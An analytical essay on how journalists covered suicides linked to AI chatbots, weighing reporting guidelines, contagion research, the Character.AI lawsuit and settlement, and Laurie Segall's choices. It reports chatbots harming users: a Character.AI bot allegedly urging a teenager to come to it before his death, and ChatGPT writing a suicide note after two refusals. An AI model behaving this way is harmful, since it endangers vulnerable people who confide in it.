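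The lawsuit has no bearing on whether Segall was accurate or had a right to report what she found. The First Amendment protects her journalism more clearly than it protects a chatbot's replies. Whichever side had won on free-speech grounds, the bots would still have made the claims Segall described, and any mistakes in her account would have remained.

The free-speech objection affects what lawmakers could do in response to Segall's call for action. It would apply directly to a law that dictates what a fictional character may say. A law requiring a helpline notice would be easier to defend, although it might still be challenged. The Dispatch notes that First Amendment problems have already blocked laws on online speech in various states.

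### The ban and the settlement

In January 2025 the company argued that a victory for Garcia would violate users' right to receive its characters' speech. In November it ended open-ended chat, the kind of conversation it had defended in court, for everyone under 18. These positions are legally consistent, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make a company do and leaves the company free to withdraw its own product. But the ban suggests that the company needed these conversations less than it had implied in its court papers.

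The ban doesn't show that the chats caused Setzer's death. In the BBC's *'A predator in your home'*, the company said that it "denies the allegations" and hoped the changes would take concerns about younger users "off the table". A company can have good reasons to drop a risky feature, including pressure from regulators, without having caused a particular death. US courts are wary of the same inference and generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety measure to prove negligence, partly because that would discourage companies from making improvements. The ban doesn't clear the company either, because the company could have adopted it in response to a real danger.

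The lawsuit ended soon afterwards. *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (The Sun Daily, 2026) quotes a filing of 7 January 2026 that announced "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". Clare Duffy reported for CNN that the settlement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST, gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

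A settlement is poor evidence of who was right. Defendants settle when they expect to lose, but also to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Garcia had reason to settle too, because Bergman expected the free-speech question to go to an appeals court and possibly the Supreme Court, where she could have lost. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early successes like Conway's ruling might be "false hope". No appeals court reviewed that ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

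No court ruled on causation either. In a September 2025 filing, Garcia's lawyers were still telling Conway that it was too early to require proof and that whoever decided the facts at trial should settle the question. They also described what they considered their most significant evidence so far, a message Setzer sent to the character minutes before he died. Its words are blacked out in the public copy. Garcia told the Senate that month that she had not been allowed to read her son's final words, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

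## 2026: how a suicide linked to a chatbot should be reported, and Segall's case for her approach

Journalists had been printing Setzer's last known exchange with the bot since October 2024, against standard advice on covering suicide. Health bodies give that advice because publicity about one suicide can lead to others, an effect called suicide contagion.

### The guidelines and the reasons for them

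The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) advises journalists to leave out the method and the place, because a reader already at risk may copy them. It asks them not to lead with a suicide or keep repeating the story, because prominent, repeated coverage has the strongest link to imitation. It also advises against printing suicide notes or final text messages, even ones already public, because these can romanticise a death and lead readers to identify with the person who died. The guide discourages the phrase "committed suicide", which implies a crime and adds to the stigma that keeps people from seeking help.

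According to the guide, journalists should also tell people where to find help, ideally at the start of the report, and should list only a few services because a long list can overwhelm readers. They should include stories of people who got through a crisis. Interviews with bereaved relatives are valuable, according to the guide, but acute grief and hindsight can distort what relatives remember, and some are at risk themselves.

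The guide says that suicide always involves many factors, and that naming only one is inaccurate and may increase suicidal thoughts in a reader with the same problem. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British charity Samaritans, is less absolute, saying that "most of the time" no single event or factor is responsible. Reporting on Suicide, a set of American recommendations, asks journalists to describe risk factors instead of speculating. This is hard to do, and even its own example swaps one apparent cause for another by replacing "John took his own life because he lost his job" with a sentence about years of depression.

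Many journalists know this advice. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Safe reporting saves lives* describes a 2020 University of Washington study in which 35 of 50 journalists knew about suicide contagion and said their newsrooms tried to avoid it. In September 2026, a University of Hong Kong centre extended its suicide reporting recommendations to social media, according to RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026).

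### How good the evidence on contagion is

In the 1970s the sociologist David Phillips compared American suicides in months with and without a front-page newspaper story about a suicide. In the 20 years he studied, 33 months had such a story, and suicides rose significantly in 26 of them.

More than 100 studies have followed. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* summarises a meta-analysis of 31 of them, covering 1947 to 2016, which found that suicides by a particular method rose by 30% when reports had described that method. According to the World Health Organization, the meta-analysis also found that suicides rose by 13% in the one to two months after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide. It found no clear rise after reporting of suicide in general, which matters here because Setzer was not famous.

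The studies of celebrity suicides also have problems. After the actor Robin Williams died in August 2014, the United States recorded 1,841 more suicides than expected by the end of the year, a rise of about 10%. But people would have heard of his death and mourned him even if every newspaper had followed the guidelines, so bad reporting may not explain the whole increase. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers may also have picked deaths that seemed to have a large effect and ignored the rest.

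*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily data from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4% on average within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide. A rise that soon after the reports is less likely to be a coincidence. Women and younger people were more likely to be affected.

Madelyn Gould and colleagues, who studied suicide clusters among young people, reported the finding closest to Setzer's case. They found that the first death in a cluster was often linked to more prominent and more detailed newspaper stories. Imitation is also most likely when the reader resembles the person who died. A story about Setzer would put a lonely teenager attached to a chatbot at particular risk, but it could also warn them.

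Researchers disagree more about fiction. The Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* came out at the end of March 2017. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was about 29% higher in April than earlier trends predicted. Daniel Romer reanalysed the figures and found that the rise among boys in April was no greater than the rise in March, when the series could not yet have had much effect.

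Stories about coping may protect people. The World Health Organization reports that suicidal thoughts fell slightly among vulnerable people who saw such stories, and that there is newer evidence of fewer suicidal acts. Samaritans describes this as a smaller body of research. Together, the studies are a strong reason to leave out the method and a good reason for restraint in reporting teenagers' deaths, but they don't justify ignoring a death like Setzer's.

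### The complaint about John Oliver

Complaints that journalists oversimplify suicide are older than chatbots. Poynter (2013), the journalism institute, accused reporters of "gross oversimplification" for blaming teenagers' suicides on bullying. In May 2026, Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* made a similar complaint about an episode of *Last Week Tonight*, the comedian John Oliver's television show. The article does not mention Segall or Setzer.

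It accuses him of presenting chatbots as the cause of several suicides and of dwelling on the methods. He also said "committed suicide" and implied that users had "AI psychosis", which the article calls a media-invented label with little basis in clinical research. It also objects that Oliver cited a study in which one in eight young people used chatbots for mental health support, but left out its finding that over 90% of them found the advice helpful. He didn't mention that many chatbots had become better at recognising suicidal intent, or that some users credit one with saving their lives.

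The complaint about language is sound, since the guidelines warn against the same things. The evidence of benefit is weaker. The 90% figure measures whether people felt helped, not how they fared later. Many of the testimonies come from anonymous users online and exclude people who died, so they are as selective as the cases that lawyers collect.

Techdirt also says that users in the lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that reporters rarely ask why nobody noticed. That is a fair question, but a user who was already vulnerable may have been easier for a chatbot to harm, so the earlier signs do not rule out harm from the chatbot.

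News coverage may be more careful than Oliver was. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon examined 71 articles about 36 cases. The most common causal term was "alleged", in 33 of the 61 articles they could classify, although they had expected many articles to claim more about causes than their evidence supported. But the sourcing was thin. Thirty-four of 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one on police or medical documents. A reporter who writes "alleged" and relies on chat logs has been careful about the claim but still hasn't told readers what else was happening in the person's life.

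### What silence would cost

RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, guidance from an American association of broadcast and digital journalists, rejects the idea that less coverage always means less harm. People who don't know about a problem are less able to recognise it or organise a response. The argument is especially strong when the problem is a product, because its maker can change it and parents can remove it from a phone. After press attention, Character.AI changed its self-harm pop-up and minors' access to open-ended chat. Nobody has measured whether these changes saved lives, so their benefit cannot be weighed numerically against the risk of contagion.

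Laura Reiley, a journalist for more than 30 years, has tried to give such a warning about her daughter's death. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Months later, her family learned that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Reiley described this in a New York Times essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, and shared the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

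NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, published in August 2026, is a useful but imperfect model. It opens with a crisis hotline. It describes Rottenberg's anxiety, lost sleep, job search, physical health problems and shame, and says that her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. It reports that the bot twice refused to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. It doesn't print the note, so readers learn how the product failed without seeing the words that the guidelines say to leave out. A psychologist who was suicidal as a young adult says that many people in the same position have found someone they could trust. The article is less careful when it says the bot failed to do what a therapist would do, because it cannot show that a therapist's questions would have changed the outcome.

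Reiley makes only a limited claim about the chatbot's role in her daughter's death. She believes that without it her daughter would probably have shown more of her distress to other people and "might be alive today". She and her husband chose not to sue, so she does not stand to win damages. She does campaign for regulation, however, and hindsight could bias her judgement as it could any bereaved parent's.

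Rottenberg told ChatGPT she was suicidal, but nobody close to her found out how serious it was. Her case complicates Techdirt's hope that people's openness with chatbots could lead to earlier help, and Segall's complaint that Character.AI lacked a self-harm resource. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line and professional help, but Reiley thinks its advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came in bullet points.

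### The October 2024 coverage, rule by rule

Segall was a guest in the CBS News report and on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. She did not write the CBS article or, as far as is known, the podcast notes, so other people made most of the choices in them.

CBS News and the Center for Humane Technology both followed some of the basic rules for reporting suicide. Neither used "suicide" in its headline or "committed" in its text. CBS ended with details of 988 and a second helpline. The Center gave 988 and put a content warning at the top. CBS's written report has no warning, although Samaritans considers warnings helpful and the BBC later put one above its own interview with Garcia.

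CBS handled the suicide method badly. It printed a quotation in which Garcia revealed the method and where in the house her son died, and it added that a younger child saw the aftermath, though none of these details helps a reader understand the app.

The CBS report also repeated Garcia's description of her son as brilliant, an honour student and an athlete. Reporting on Suicide advises against such details because readers may identify too closely with the person. Its example replaces a description of a boy as swim captain and class president with the statement that he "had many friends". But some of the detail was useful, because Garcia went on to say that her son had lost interest in sport, fishing and hiking, a change another parent might recognise.

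The last messages are a harder case. All three sets of guidelines advise against publishing them, but CBS published them anyway. The rule makes most sense for words that a person leaves behind, whereas half of this exchange came from a company's product, whose behavior was the subject of the lawsuit. CBS could still have reported, without quoting the endearments, that shortly before the boy died the bot urged him to come to it and offered him no help. A court or a detailed analysis needs the exact words because people disagree about their meaning, but a morning television audience doesn't need them.

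CBS took a greater risk by publishing Garcia's belief that her son thought he could enter the bot's world by dying. A reader in love with a chatbot might find the idea attractive. The World Health Organization asks journalists not to romanticise suicide or present it as a solution. CBS also quoted nobody who had survived a crisis and could offer an alternative to suicide.

CBS carefully attributed the claims about the cause of the suicide to Garcia and her lawsuit, and it printed the company's answers. But it mentioned none of the other possible causes besides the chatbot.

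The Center for Humane Technology was less careful and presented Garcia's allegation of abuse as fact. In November, it introduced a follow-up episode, an interview with one of Garcia's lawyers and the Center's own policy director, by saying that Garcia's son died "seconds after interacting with an AI companion". That wording suggests, from timing alone, that the chatbot caused his death.

Segall is responsible for her own podcast. In her May 2026 episode she said that Garcia had lost her son "to an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot", which makes the relationship sound like the only cause. She was more careful in her next sentence, saying that he ended his life after developing the relationship. The transcript has no content warning at the start or crisis line at the end, although she and her guest, Tristan Harris, discuss two young people's suicides and repeat Setzer's last messages. Anyone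 trying to warn parents has to repeat the warning, which conflicts with the advice not to keep retelling a suicide. But Segall could have repeated what she had found out about the app without repeating those messages.

### The Center's role in her sourcing

The Center, which had introduced Segall to Garcia, was also helping Garcia's side in court and campaigning for regulation of the industry. It seems to have helped other news organisations too, because Fortune credited it for a photograph of Garcia and her son.

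No published critic is known to have raised this concern about Segall. Reporters often meet sources through advocacy groups, and the introduction does not make Garcia's account less likely to be true. But it does give the audience a reason to ask who chose the story and what they wanted from it. In its code of ethics, the Society of Professional Journalists asks reporters to identify sources clearly, so that the public can judge their reliability and motives, and to disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest. A good disclosure would have said who introduced Segall to Garcia, that the group was advising on the lawsuit, and whether it had any control over the interview, though nothing suggests that it did.

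The written material from October 2024 does not include this information. CBS News introduced Segall as the head of a company focused on society and AI and did not mention the Center. The Center's notes did not mention its own work on the case either. Segall or the host may have explained the connection aloud. The Center had at least as strong a duty to put it in writing, because it was promoting an interview with someone whose lawsuit it was helping.

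Such a disclosure can be short. When Crisis Now interviewed Reiley, the interviewer disclosed in two sentences being part of a class action against Anthropic, another AI company, over pirated books. In May 2026, Segall did mention the introduction, and Harris, the Center's co-founder, mentioned its advisory work, but only in passing and about 18 months after the interview.

### Segall's reasons

Segall is not known to have replied publicly to any critic of the coverage. She gives her reasons mainly in the 2026 episode of Mostly Human. The episode's automatic transcript does not label the speakers, but it is usually clear from context who is talking.

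She said that chatbots with apparent empathy could do great harm to children and that "no one was talking about it". This is a reasonable defence of giving the story prominence in October 2024, even if "no one" is an exaggeration. It is a weaker reason for retelling Setzer's death in 2026, since by then Techdirt was calling the mainstream coverage saturated.

Segall gave CBS a better reason, which is that most parents may not have heard of Character.AI. Setzer's parents hadn't. A parent who learned of the app from her reporting could act without seeing Setzer's last messages or accepting any particular account of why he died.

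Segall also presents herself as a heavy user. She told Harris that she talks to ChatGPT all the time, about business and about a relative's illness, and that her husband jokes that it is the third in their relationship. She asked why she was so addicted to it. Her own use makes it harder to accuse her of condemning something she doesn't understand. But an audience can learn little about Setzer from it, because a journalist asking ChatGPT for medical information is in a very different position from a 14-year-old in a romance with a fictional character.

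Segall expects large benefits from AI. In the episode she said that many people cannot afford a therapist and asked how companies could widen access to therapy and medical information without creating unhealthy attachment. In her podcast's introduction, Mostly Human similarly promises to help build a future in which everyone benefits from innovation. Techdirt faulted Oliver for leaving out people's good experiences, and Segall's coverage is more balanced than his on this point.

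She also described a personal reason. She was about five months pregnant with a son when she interviewed Garcia, and said the story felt very personal. The World Health Organization recognises that covering suicide can affect journalists and asks their employers to support them. Segall's openness helps listeners understand why she cared so much, but it is also a reason for an editor to check the story closely.

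Segall's earlier reporting on social media also shaped her view. She worries that chatbots will go further than personalised feeds by reflecting users' own beliefs back at them. A listener can accept this argument about where the technology may be heading without deciding what caused Setzer's death.

In these remarks, Segall answers the charge that she is hostile to technology in general, but she only partly answers the charge of moral panic, because a person who likes chatbots can still overestimate their dangers. She doesn't explain here why she gave so little attention to other possible causes, why she left out the company's claim that Setzer had rewritten the most explicit messages, or how she kept her distance from the group that introduced her to Garcia. She also doesn't mention contagion or the reporting guidelines in the episode, so her remarks don't show how she weighed the risk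 of repeating the boy's last words.
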